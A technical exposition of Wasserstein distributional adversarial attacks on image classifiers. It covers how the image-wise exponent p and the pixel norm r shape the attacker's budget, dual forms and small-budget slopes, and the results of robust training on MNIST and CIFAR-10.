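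Kuhn and colleagues show that when $p = 1$ and the loss is convex on an unbounded space, the worst-case expected loss is the ordinary expected loss plus $\delta$ times the greatest slope of the loss. Usually no distribution attains this value, but the attacker can approach it by moving a share $f$ of the probability a distance $\delta/f$ and letting $f$ shrink toward zero. Such attacks are impossible on images because pixel values are bounded.

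### The pointwise attack as a special case

For $p = \infty$, the attacker's problem separates into one problem per image:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\delta} \mathbf{E}_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] = \mathbf{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\delta} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average of the pointwise worst losses, with $x'$ restricted to $[0,1]^n$. For any $Q$ in the ball, some coupling moves every image by at most $\delta$, so the loss at each destination is at most the worst loss within $\delta$ of the original. Averaging shows that the left-hand side cannot be larger than the right. Conversely, the attacker can attain the right-hand side by moving every image to its worst point within $\delta$, because the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Splitting an image among several destinations doesn't help him, because the average loss over them cannot exceed the loss at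 the worst one. Kuhn and colleagues prove the result for any reference distribution on a compact space when the loss is upper semicontinuous, which includes every continuous loss.

For finite $p$, an attack can still move each image to its worst point within $\delta$, since the average of $d^{\,p}$ is then at most $\delta^p$. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as large as the pointwise average. Staib and Jegelka prove this inequality for every $p$ and equality for $p = \infty$.

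Linear regression shows the gap exactly. The model predicts a number $y$ by $\langle\theta, x\rangle$, and its loss is the squared error. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, use $p = 2$ and the Euclidean norm and let the attacker change $x$ but not $y$. If $R$ is the root mean square of the errors $y - \langle\theta,x\rangle$, the worst-case loss is

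$$\big(R + \delta\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 .$$

A pointwise attacker can enlarge every error by $\delta\|\theta\|_2$. The average loss then becomes $R^2 + 2\delta\|\theta\|_2 M + \delta^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, where $M$ is the mean absolute error. Since $M$ is at most $R$, this loss never exceeds the loss under the distributional attacker, and the two are equal only if all errors have the same size. Suppose four records have errors of 2, 0, 0 and 0, so that $R = 1$ and $M = 0.5$, and let $\delta\|\theta\|_2 = 0.1$. The loss without an attack is 1. The pointwise attacker raises it to 1.11 and the distributional attacker to 1.21. The distributional attacker uses the whole budget on the record with the error of 2 and moves it by $2\delta$, the distance the formula allows for a quarter of the data.

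### A price for movement

For finite $p$, one can replace the limit on the average movement with a price $\lambda$ per unit of $d^{\,p}$. The worst-case loss then has the dual form

$$\sup_{Q\in B_\delta(P)} \mathbf{E}_Q\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] = \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p + \mathbf{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(L(f_\theta(x'),y) - \lambda\|x'-x\|_r^{\,p}\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound for every $\lambda \ge 0$. If each image incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the budget it uses, then the expected loss of any attack within the budget equals the expected loss minus the penalty, plus the expected penalty. The loss minus the penalty on each image is at most the inner supremum, and the expected penalty is at most $\lambda\delta^p$. The bound is exact at the best $\lambda$ under mild conditions on the loss, but this is harder to prove. Given $\lambda$, the attacker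 can treat each image separately, because the images are connected only through their shared $\lambda$.

Suppose the losses on two images rise by 3 and by 4 per unit of movement, and let $\delta = 0.1$. For $p = 2$, the net gain on an image with slope $g$ is $gd - \lambda d^2$, which is largest at $d = g/(2\lambda)$. The two movements together use the whole budget when $\lambda$ is about 17.7. For $p = 1$, $\lambda$ is 4, so moving the first image gives a negative net gain and moving the second gives a net gain of zero. The whole budget therefore goes to the second image.

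| Exponent | Movement of first image | Movement of second image | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.354 |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.350 |

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the network and on $\delta$. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, prove that it is at most $L\delta^{-(p-1)}$ for exponents up to 2, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with Euclidean distance. For higher exponents, their bound has an extra factor that depends on the dimension. The bound is $L$ for $p = 1$, whatever the budget, and $L/\delta$ for $p = 2$, which grows as the budget shrinks. An algorithm can therefore search for $\lambda$ in a finite interval. Liu, Khan and colleagues also note that the dual form does not cover $p = \infty$, where the average of the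 worst losses at each point replaces it.

Sinha and colleagues skip this search and train the network on the net losses with $\lambda$ fixed, $p = 2$ and the Euclidean norm. If $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the curvature of a smooth loss, the net loss is concave in the perturbed image, and gradient ascent finds its maximum. But the radius $\delta$ is then no longer chosen in advance and depends on the slopes of the loss. In the example, if both slopes double and $\lambda$ stays at 17.7, both movements double and the radius rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The slopes change throughout training, and training against attacks tends to flatten them, so the radius against which the network trains may shrink as training succeeds. Staib and Jegelka add that no closed formula gives the $\lambda$ for a desired $\delta$.

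One can compute the radius afterwards as the square root of the mean squared movement. If the maximization succeeded, the perturbed images form a worst-case distribution for the ball of this radius. Sinha and colleagues did this on MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and used the radius as the budget for the pointwise training methods they compared with their own. They set the penalty $\lambda$ to about 0.37, at which the penalized loss was concave for 98% of the training images. They also attacked networks from five training methods using the same $\lambda$ for each. The mean squared movement of the test images differed by orders of magnitude between networks, so the same $\lambda$ corresponded to very different radii.

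A fixed $\lambda$ can still certify a network for a $\delta$ chosen in advance, since the right-hand side of the dual form is an upper bound for every $\lambda$ and every $\delta$. The bound is tight only at the radius that corresponds to the chosen $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 17.7$ and the original slopes, the bound on the rise in expected loss at $\delta = 0.2$ is 0.88, while the true worst case is 0.71. In the experiments, the method matched or outperformed pointwise training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones, for which $\lambda$ is too small to make the net loss concave.

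### Early evidence from MNIST

Staib and Jegelka wanted to set $\delta$ in advance, so they kept the constraint and divided the budget batch by batch. Their program stores an allowance for each training image, initially 0.1 under the $l_\infty$ norm. For each batch, it pools the images' allowances, finds a more damaging way to divide the total and stores the new allowances. It then updates the network on the perturbed images. The faster version attacks each batch in a single step, much like FGSM.

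They trained networks on MNIST in this way with $p = 2$, 3, 4 and 7. As $p$ rose, the allowances gathered around 0.1, the value that every image has under a pointwise attack. Markov's inequality partly explains this, since it implies that at most 25% of the images can move by 0.2 or more for $p = 2$, but at most 0.8% for $p = 7$. The allowances below 0.1 rise because a high exponent also makes each image's share depend less on its loss gradient. The networks' errors under attack also approached those of a network trained with FGSM. This confirms that the algorithm behaves as the theory predicts, though on an easy data set and with an approximate attack.

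The experiment gives less support to the idea that training against a distributional attacker works better than training against a pointwise one. Ordinary training did worst under a 15-step pointwise attack, as expected. With $p = 2$, the slower version of the algorithm, which takes several steps per batch, produced a more robust network than the fast version, which did about as well as the method of Sinha and colleagues. But single-step FGSM training was competitive with the slower version, and training with the iterated pointwise attack did best of all. Staib and Jegelka suggest that the distributional algorithms may not have reached the optimum, or that training may have traded some pointwise robustness for robustness to a stronger attacker. Their tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because every test attack was pointwise.

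Images can exchange budget only with others in the same batch, and training became less stable as the batches became smaller. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) gives each batch a budget in proportion to the size of its loss gradients, relative to a running average for the whole data set. A batch of vulnerable images receives more than $\delta$, and a batch of resistant ones receives less. For $p = 2$, the mean square of the batch budgets is still $\delta^2$ if the running average is accurate, so the total budget is unchanged.

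### What does a finite exponent model?

One argument for finite $p$ is that a whole population of images can change without an attacker. Sinha and colleagues mention shifts in the inputs and in the underlying domain among their motives, and Bai and colleagues link the distributional threat to generalizing to new distributions. If a hospital replaces a scanner, for example, some images will look almost the same as before and others quite different. An engineer could estimate the average change by comparing old and new scans, but would have no reason to expect a single limit to hold for every image.

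This argument favours a finite exponent only if the shift is uneven. If the new scanner darkens every image equally, the distance is the same for every $p$. The worst distribution in the ball is also a pessimistic model of a new scanner, because the scanner's changes aren't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. If the scanner ruins a few images completely and changes the rest slightly, another ambiguity set may fit better. Kuhn and colleagues discuss the Lévy-Prokhorov ball, which lets every image move by up to $\delta$ and a share $\delta$ of them move any distance.

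A second argument for a common budget, made by Staib and Jegelka, is that it matches the intuition that some images are easier to attack than others. An attacker limited to the same $\delta$ for every image wastes it on images that he cannot push across the decision boundary, and needs only a fraction of it on others. A common budget lets him concentrate the perturbation where it causes errors.

One can object that real attackers usually have no budget shared across images. A user who uploads a doctored photo to a content filter gains nothing when other users leave their photos unchanged. He is limited by how much he can change his own picture before a person notices, and this limit applies to each image separately, as with $p = \infty$. Robust accuracy for $p = 1$ or 2 may then be low because of attacks that nobody could carry out.

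Some attackers control many images, for example by tampering with a camera or by uploading thousands of pictures from their own accounts. If the operator monitors only the average distortion, these attackers really do have a common budget. Even unrelated attackers can behave as if they shared one. Suppose that each risks detection in proportion to $d^{\,p}$ and weighs this risk against the loss he causes. Each then solves the inner problem of the dual form on his own image. If they all face the same penalty weight $\lambda$, their images together form a worst-case distribution for some ball with exponent $p$, even without coordination. However, this argument fixes $\lambda$ instead of the budget $\delta$, so $\delta$ depends on the network, and two networks that face the same attackers should be compared at the same $\lambda$.

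The larger ball contains every pointwise attack, so a guarantee proven for it also covers those attacks. But a network trained against an approximate attack on the larger ball may be less robust to pointwise attacks than one trained against them directly. In the MNIST experiment, the networks trained pointwise were the most robust to pointwise attacks.

The other objection is that if an image moves far enough, its label may no longer be correct, as with the photos that the attacker turned grey.

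A cap on each movement deals with this problem. The attacker must then satisfy $d_i \le c$ for every image as well as the limit on the average of $d_i^{\,p}$. With $c = \delta$ this is the pointwise attack, and with $c = n^{1/r}$ the cap has no effect. In between, the worst-case loss is at least that of a pointwise attack with budget $\delta$ and at most that of one with budget $c$. In the dual form, the only change is that the search for each perturbed image stops at distance $c$, as if any longer movement had infinite transport cost. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest infinite costs to confine an attack to a small region of the image.

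The designer can choose $c$ so that people still recognize every image. With $\delta = 8/255$ and $c = 16/255$, the attacker can move half of the images as far as the cap when $p = 1$ and a quarter when $p = 2$, but he can no longer turn a typical photo grey. In the example with slopes 3 and 4, a cap of 0.15 at $p = 1$ changes the movements from 0 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.15, and the rise in expected loss falls from 0.400 to 0.375. The attacker can still shift budget between unrelated images, but the cap limits how much extra any image can receive, and this limit shrinks as $c$ approaches $\delta$.

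## The norm r and the division of the budget among pixels

The exponent $p$ limits how unevenly the attacker can move the images. For an image moved a given distance, the norm $r$ determines how the attacker can change its pixels.

### Budgets for a single image

Suppose the attacker changes $k$ of the $n$ pixels by the same amount $t$ and leaves the others alone. The perturbation has length $k^{1/r}t$, so a budget of $\delta$ for this image allows

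$$t = \delta\,k^{-1/r}.$$

| Pixels changed | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ | $r = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| 4 | $\delta/4$ | $\delta/2$ | $\delta$ |
| 100 | $\delta/100$ | $\delta/10$ | $\delta$ |
| 3,072 | $\delta/3{,}072$ | $\delta/55$ | $\delta$ |

With $r = 1$, the budget limits the total change. The training study *S2O* (2026) uses a budget of 12 for tests on CIFAR-10, which lets an attacker turn 12 black pixels fully bright or change all 3,072 pixels by about 1/255. With $r = 2$, the budget limits the sum of the squared changes, often called the energy of the perturbation, so an attacker who halves each change can alter four times as many pixels. With $r = \infty$, the budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full $\delta$.

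### The worst perturbation of a linear score

We use a linear score $\langle w, x\rangle + b$ to see which of these options the attacker prefers. We assume that the classifier is correct when the score is positive, and we ignore the limits on pixel values for now. A perturbation $v$ lowers the score by $-\langle w, v\rangle$.

For $r = \infty$, each pixel contributes $-w_j v_j$, which is at most $\delta|w_j|$. The attacker reaches this limit at every pixel with $v_j = -\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, and the score falls by $\delta\|w\|_1$. For $r = 2$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the fall to $\delta\|w\|_2$. The attacker attains it with $v = -\delta w/\|w\|_2$, which changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. For $r = 1$,

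$$-\langle w, v\rangle \le \sum_j |w_j||v_j| \le \max_j |w_j| \sum_j |v_j| \le \delta\|w\|_\infty,$$

and the best attack spends the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight. In all three cases the damage is $\delta$ times the dual norm of the weights. Hölder's inequality gives the same result for the exponents in between, where the worst perturbation is

$$v_j = -\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,\frac{|w_j|^{s-1}}{\|w\|_s^{\,s-1}}.$$

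At $s = 1$ only the sign of each weight matters, and as $s$ grows, the pixels with the largest weights receive a larger share of the change. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for each attack step in adversarial training, with the loss gradient in place of $-w$.

The classifier's weights determine which budget does more damage. Suppose $k$ weights have size $a$ and the rest are zero. An $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lowers the score by about $0.031\,ka$, and an $l_2$ budget of 1/2 lowers it by $0.5\sqrt{k}\,a$. The two are equal at $k \approx 254$. The $l_2$ attacker does more damage when the classifier relies on fewer pixels than that, and the $l_\infty$ attacker does more when it relies on more.

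The limits on pixel values matter most for $r = 1$. No pixel can change by more than 1, so an attacker with a budget of 12 must alter at least 12 pixels to use it all, starting with those with the largest weights. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tighten this limit to a cap $c$ on the change to any pixel, just as one can cap how far any image moves. Against a linear score, an attacker with an $l_1$ budget $B$ would then change the $B/c$ pixels with the largest weights by $c$ each. The cap weakens the attack only slightly if those weights are nearly equal.

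On trained networks, the cap reduced the attacks' success only slightly. Shirian and colleagues ran three established $l_1$ attacks on networks without adversarial training, in 18 combinations of attack, network and data set. For each combination, they found the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that it turns into errors. That cap was always 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, although the largest change to any pixel typically fell by 80%. For example, one attack with $B = 4$ on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255, which forces it to alter at least 64 pixels to use its full budget. Because $\|v\|_2^2 \le \|v\|_1\|v\|_\infty$, every perturbation under these two limits has an $l_2$ length of at most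 0.501, which is almost exactly the usual $l_2$ budget for CIFAR-10.

In a few cases, the attack succeeded more often under the cap, as on a vision transformer for ImageNet, where success rose from 63.5% to 67.3%. The capped set is part of the uncapped one, so the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations available to it. Shirian and colleagues also found that the attack has to respect the cap while it searches. Clipping a finished perturbation wastes budget that the attack could have used on other pixels, and this lowered success by up to 88 percentage points. Adversarially trained networks varied more in how well they withstood capped attacks, so no single cap suits all networks.

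### Opposite directions for r and p

At equal $\delta$, a larger $r$ gives the attacker a larger set of perturbations. To see this, take $r < r'$ and scale $v$ so that $\|v\|_r = 1$. No entry of $v$ then exceeds 1 in size, so $|v_j|^{r'} \le |v_j|^r$. Adding these up gives $\|v\|_{r'} \le 1$. Together with the reverse bound from Jensen's inequality,

$$\|v\|_{r'} \le \|v\|_r \le n^{1/r - 1/r'}\,\|v\|_{r'}.$$

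If $r < r'$, any perturbation within $\delta$ in the $l_r$ norm is also within $\delta$ in the $l_{r'}$ norm. The same holds for Wasserstein balls with the same $p$ and $\delta$, since a norm that makes every movement no longer also makes the distance between distributions no longer. With $r$ and $\delta$ fixed, a larger $p$ gives a smaller ball. For a given $\delta$, the attacker therefore has the most freedom with $p = 1$ and $r = \infty$ and the least with $p = \infty$ and $r = 1$.

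The directions differ because the pixel norm sums over pixels, whereas the Wasserstein distance averages over images. Every pixel norm assigns the same length to a change in a single pixel, but changing further pixels adds less to that length when $r$ is larger. The Wasserstein distance is the same for every $p$ when all images move equally, and a smaller $p$ reduces the distance when the movement is concentrated on a few images.

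Averaging over pixels as well as images reverses the order for $r$. Replacing $\|v\|_r$ with $n^{-1/r}\|v\|_r$ is equivalent to giving each norm its own radius, set so that changing every pixel by the same amount uses exactly the budget. For a change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the radii are 96.4 for $l_1$, 1.74 for $l_2$ and 0.031 for $l_\infty$. The $l_1$ set then contains the $l_2$ set, which contains the $l_\infty$ set, so a smaller $r$ gives a larger set, just as a smaller $p$ does.

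At a fixed $\delta$, raising $r$ gives the attacker more freedom while raising $p$ gives less, even though $p$ is called the "index of image-wise flexibility" and $r$ the "index of pixel-wise flexibility". For both indices, a lower value favours uneven changes over even ones.

Summing also makes an $l_1$ or $l_2$ budget depend on the size of the image. If we double the height and width of a picture and change every pixel by the same amount, the $l_2$ length of the change doubles and its $l_1$ length quadruples. A change of 8/255 to every pixel has an $l_2$ length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The budget does not depend on the number of images in the data set, because $W_p$ averages over them.

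### The usual budgets for CIFAR-10

RobustBench reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $l_2$ budget of 1/2, and Bai and colleagues use the same two values in their main comparison of attacks. For these two budgets and the $l_1$ budget of 12, the following table gives the largest $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ norm that a perturbation within the budget can have.

| Budget | Greatest $l_1$ length | Greatest $l_2$ length | Greatest $l_\infty$ length |
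|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ up to 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| $l_2$ up to 1/2 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $l_1$ up to 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |

(The last row assumes that at least 12 pixels are fully black or fully bright.)

Neither of the two RobustBench sets contains the other. A change of 8/255 to every pixel has an $l_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the $l_2$ budget of 0.5. An attacker with the $l_2$ budget can change a single pixel by 0.5, about 16 times what the $l_\infty$ budget allows, but can change each pixel by only 2.3/255 if he spreads the budget evenly.

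As a rule of thumb for comparing the two norms, Bai and colleagues write that changing a third of the pixels by 4/255 roughly corresponds to an $l_2$ attack of strength 1/2. The arithmetic is right, because a third of 3,072 is 1,024 and $\sqrt{1024} \times 4/255 \approx 0.502$. But 4/255 is only half of the usual $l_\infty$ budget. At 8/255, the $l_2$ budget covers only 254 pixels, about a twelfth of the image. An $l_\infty$ attacker also has no reason to leave two thirds of the pixels unchanged, so the rule describes a typical perturbation of that $l_2$ length but doesn't imply that the two budgets are equally strong.

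### Transfer of robustness between norms

The inequality between norms guarantees that some robustness transfers from one norm to another. If no perturbation of $l_2$ length up to 1/2 changes the prediction on an image, then changing every pixel by up to 2.3/255 cannot change it either. Robustness to 8/255 in the $l_\infty$ norm guarantees robustness to $l_2$ perturbations only up to a length of 0.031, about 6% of the usual budget of 1/2, and to $l_1$ perturbations only up to the same length, less than 0.3% of a budget of 12. Any robustness beyond these guarantees depends on the network.

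*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under attacks in several norms. Their robustness averaged over the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under $l_\infty$ attacks alone, and in the worst case over the norms it was 23.5 points lower. In the norm-by-norm results for four representative models, networks trained against $l_\infty$ attacks were consistently least robust to $l_1$ attacks, for which the guarantee is also weakest.

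A linear classifier suggests why robustness to $l_\infty$ attacks can conflict with robustness to $l_1$ attacks. To resist an $l_\infty$ attack, the classifier needs weights with a small $l_1$ norm, which it can achieve by relying on a few pixels with large weights. An $l_1$ attack targets exactly those pixels. Spreading the weights over many pixels helps against the $l_1$ attack but makes it easier for an $l_\infty$ attack to add up small effects. This is only a partial explanation because deep networks are not linear, but Wang and colleagues describe a similar conflict in networks between $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, where training against one usually lowers robustness to the other. Earlier remedies mixed attacks in several norms during training. Wang and colleagues instead train a separate copy of the network for each norm, repeatedly average the copies' parameters and restart each copy from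 the average. They report that the conflict is weaker in the averaged network.

A classifier can also be judged by its union accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly under every attack in a set. This cannot exceed its lowest accuracy in any single norm. *S2O*, which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to adversarial training, reports the best union accuracy so far at two choices of radii. The first is 2/255 for $l_\infty$, 0.5 for $l_2$ and 12 for $l_1$. A change of 2/255 to every pixel has an $l_2$ length of 0.43, so the $l_2$ test makes the $l_\infty$ test redundant if the attack finds the worst perturbation. The second choice is 8/255, 1.5 and 12, for which no test makes another redundant.

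Any measurement of transfer therefore depends on the radii. With another $l_1$ budget, the same networks could show a drop smaller or larger than 23.5 points. Comparisons at a single radius are unstable even within one norm. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the $l_2$ radius on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against the radius for each norm and comparing each network's curve with the best accuracy that any network attains at each radius.

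### Transport of brightness within one image

The word Wasserstein has a second use in this literature. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats the brightness of a single image as mass spread over its pixels and measures how far an attacker has to move that mass to produce another image. The paper contrasts this with the work of Sinha and colleagues, who perturb the distribution of the data.

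In their construction, one first scales both images so that their pixel values add up to 1. A transport plan $\Pi$ has entries $\Pi_{ij}$ that give the amount of brightness carried from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and a cost matrix $C$ gives the distance between the two positions. The distance between the images $x$ and $x'$ is then

$$T(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij},$$

where the rows of $\Pi$ add up to the pixel values of $x$ and the columns to those of $x'$. Brightness stays within its colour channel, and to save computation the attack moves it only within a window of 5 by 5 pixels.

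This distance is small when an edge shifts slightly. In a row of three bright pixels followed by three dark ones, shifting the bright block one place to the right gives a distance of 1, because all the brightness moves by one pixel. But the shift changes two pixels completely, so it has the greatest possible $l_\infty$ length. Turning the whole row mid-grey gives a larger distance, 1.5, because half of the brightness moves three places, but a smaller $l_\infty$ length, 0.5.

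Wong and colleagues reported that their attack lowered the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1, which is enough to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. Adversarial training raised the accuracy under this attack to 76%.

Two papers from 2020 found that the attack was much weaker than it could have been. After each step, the attack has to return the image to the permitted set. Wong and colleagues did this approximately, by smoothing the transport problem with an entropy term. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, computed this projection exactly. At a radius of 0.005, a twentieth of the earlier radius, their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, while the older method left it at 65.6% even after they had tuned it. The 2019 perturbations had followed the shapes in the picture, which Wu, Wang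 and Yu attributed to heavy smoothing. With little or no smoothing, the attacks changed only a few pixels.

In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that dimming an image does not change its distance from the original under this definition, because the definition scales every image to a total brightness of 1. When they divided the brightness of handwritten digits by 30, the network that Wong and colleagues had trained against their attack misclassified 86% of them, all at a distance of zero. Hu and colleagues therefore required the total brightness to stay the same. They also found that clipping pixel values to the permitted range, as the 2019 program did, can push an image outside the ball. After they corrected these faults and took larger steps along the gradient, their attack reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 20% accuracy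 at a radius where the original attack left it at 82%. The 76% reported in 2019 therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

A radius of 0.005 can allow a perturbation somewhat larger than the usual $l_1$ budget of 12. A CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5 has a total brightness of 1,536, so the attacker can move 7.7 units of brightness by one pixel. Each unit is subtracted from one pixel and added to another, so the perturbation's $l_1$ norm can reach 15.4. At a radius of 0.1, the limit is 307.

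A distance of this kind can replace the $l_r$ norm inside the ball between distributions. The label-preserving cost then uses $T(x,x')$ for images with equal labels, and the definition of $W_p$ stays the same. This nests one transport problem, which moves brightness between pixels, inside another that moves probability between images. For $p = \infty$, each image may move by up to $\delta$ in the distance $T$, which is the attack of Wong and colleagues. With $p = 2$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the attacker could instead move a quarter of the images by 0.01 each. A smaller $p$ still gives a larger ball, since the argument for this works for any distance between images.

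With the correction by Hu and colleagues, $T$ is infinite when two images differ in total brightness, so a scanner that darkens every image would produce a distribution outside every ball. A designer who wants to include such changes could set a finite penalty for each unit of brightness added or removed, much as a finite $\kappa$ penalizes label changes without ruling them out.

The dual norm also needs a replacement. Moving one unit of brightness from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ lowers a linear score by $w_i - w_j$ and costs $C_{ij}$. If the image has total brightness $S$, the damage is therefore at most

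$$\delta S \max_{i \ne j} \frac{w_i - w_j}{C_{ij}},$$

where $i$ and $j$ belong to the same colour channel. The attacker reaches this bound if pixel $i$ has enough brightness to give and pixel $j$ has room for it. Large weights do no harm here as long as they vary slowly across the image, whereas under an $l_r$ budget their size alone decides the damage.

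## The worst-case loss when the budget is small

An attacker with a small budget $\delta$ for one image can raise its loss by about $\delta$ times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For a whole data set, the attacker must choose how far to move each image as well as how to change its pixels. When the budget is small, both choices have an explicit solution, and one number combines the effects of $p$ and $r$.

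Let $V(\delta)$ be the worst-case expected loss over the Wasserstein ball with budget $\delta$, so that $V(0)$ is the expected loss without an attack. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of an image. Then, for $p > 1$,

$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + o(\delta), \qquad \Upsilon = \big(\mathbf{E}_P\big[\|g\|_s^{\,q}\big]\big)^{1/q}.$$

The term $o(\delta)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ approaches zero, so $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the slope of the worst-case loss at zero budget. *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this result, and Bai and colleagues apply it to image classifiers.

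### Hölder's inequality over pixels and over images

Suppose the attacker changes the $i$-th of $N$ images by $v_i$, which has length $d_i = \|v_i\|_r$. If the changes are small, the loss on that image rises by about $\langle g_i, v_i\rangle$. The average rise satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_i \langle g_i, v_i\rangle \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i \|g_i\|_s\, d_i \;\le\; \Big(\frac1N\sum_i \|g_i\|_s^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}\Big(\frac1N\sum_i d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \;\le\; \Upsilon\,\delta .$$

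The derivation applies Hölder's inequality first over the pixels of each image, with the conjugate exponents $r$ and $s$, and then over the images, with $p$ and $q$. The last step applies the budget constraint.

The attacker reaches this bound if all three steps are equalities. Within each image, he needs the best direction $h(g_i)$, the vector of $l_r$ norm 1 that has the largest inner product with $g_i$. Across images, $d_i^{\,p}$ has to be proportional to $\|g_i\|_s^{\,q}$. Since $q/p = q-1$, the worst perturbation is

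$$v_i = \delta\,\Big(\frac{\|g_i\|_s}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1} h(g_i).$$

It uses exactly the whole budget, because $(q-1)p = q$ and so the average of $d_i^{\,p}$ is $\delta^p$.

The exponent $q-1$ equals $1/(p-1)$ and determines how strongly the movements depend on the gradients. If one image has twice the gradient norm of another, it moves 1.26 times as far for $p = 4$, twice as far for $p = 2$ and four times as far for $p = 1.5$. For $p = \infty$ the exponent is zero, and every image moves by $\delta$.

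If $r$ is also infinite, $h(g_i)$ consists of the signs of the gradient's entries, so the worst perturbation is $v_i = \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is the FGSM step. For other values of $p$ and $r$, the formula gives a distributional counterpart of FGSM. Bai and colleagues build their iterated attack by repeating it in small steps.

### The four cases with p and r equal to 2 or infinity

For example, two images of two pixels each might have gradients $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(0, 1.2)$. Their $l_1$ norms are then 0.7 and 1.2, and their $l_2$ norms are 0.5 and 1.2.

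| $p$ | $r$ | $\Upsilon$ | Value | Change to first image | Change to second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | mean of the $l_1$ gradient norms | 0.95 | $\delta\,(1, 1)$ | $\delta\,(0, 1)$ |
| ∞ | 2 | mean of the $l_2$ gradient norms | 0.85 | $\delta\,(0.6, 0.8)$ | $\delta\,(0, 1)$ |
| 2 | ∞ | root mean square of the $l_1$ gradient norms | 0.98 | $\delta\,(0.71, 0.71)$ | $\delta\,(0, 1.22)$ |
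| 2 | 2 | root mean square of the $l_2$ gradient norms | 0.92 | $\delta\,(0.33, 0.44)$ | $\delta\,(0, 1.31)$ |

In the last row, for example, $\Upsilon = \sqrt{(0.25 + 1.44)/2} \approx 0.92$, so the first image moves by $0.5/\Upsilon \approx 0.54$ times $\delta$ and the second by $1.2/\Upsilon \approx 1.31$ times $\delta$. When $p = r = 2$, the perturbation is $\delta g_i/\Upsilon$, so each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient entry, with the same constant for every image.

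Lowering $p$ from infinity to 2 replaces the mean of the gradient norms with their root mean square, which is larger unless the norms are all equal. The ratio is $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. In the example with $r = 2$, $c$ is 0.41, so the attacker gains 8%. If 1% of the images have gradients of equal, nonzero norm and the rest have zero gradient, the ratio is 10. To first order, a finite $p$ helps the attacker only to the extent that gradient norms differ between images.

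The slope $\Upsilon$ also gives an approximate value for the price $\lambda$ in the dual form of the attacker's problem. There $\lambda$ is the worst-case loss gained per extra unit of $\delta^p$, so for small budgets

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\Upsilon}{p\,\delta^{\,p-1}}.$$

For two images whose losses rise with slopes 3 and 4, $\Upsilon$ is 3.54 at $p = 2$, and a budget of 0.1 gives $\lambda = 17.7$, as found earlier. Sinha and colleagues train with a fixed $\lambda$, but one could instead use this formula to update $\lambda$ as the gradients change and keep the budget roughly constant.

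### Conditions on the loss and the images

The theorem of Bartl and colleagues requires $1 < p < \infty$ and a loss with a continuous gradient that grows no faster than $|x|^{p-1}$. The norm used to measure the gradient must also be strictly convex, meaning that the midpoint of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. This is true of the $l_s$ norm for $1 < s < \infty$ but not for $s = 1$, which corresponds to $r = \infty$. As stated, the theorem therefore excludes $p = \infty$ and $r = \infty$, and so it doesn't cover FGSM. Bai and colleagues include these cases and write that the result follows readily from the theorem and its proof. They assume only that the loss is Lipschitz, with a slope of at most $L$.

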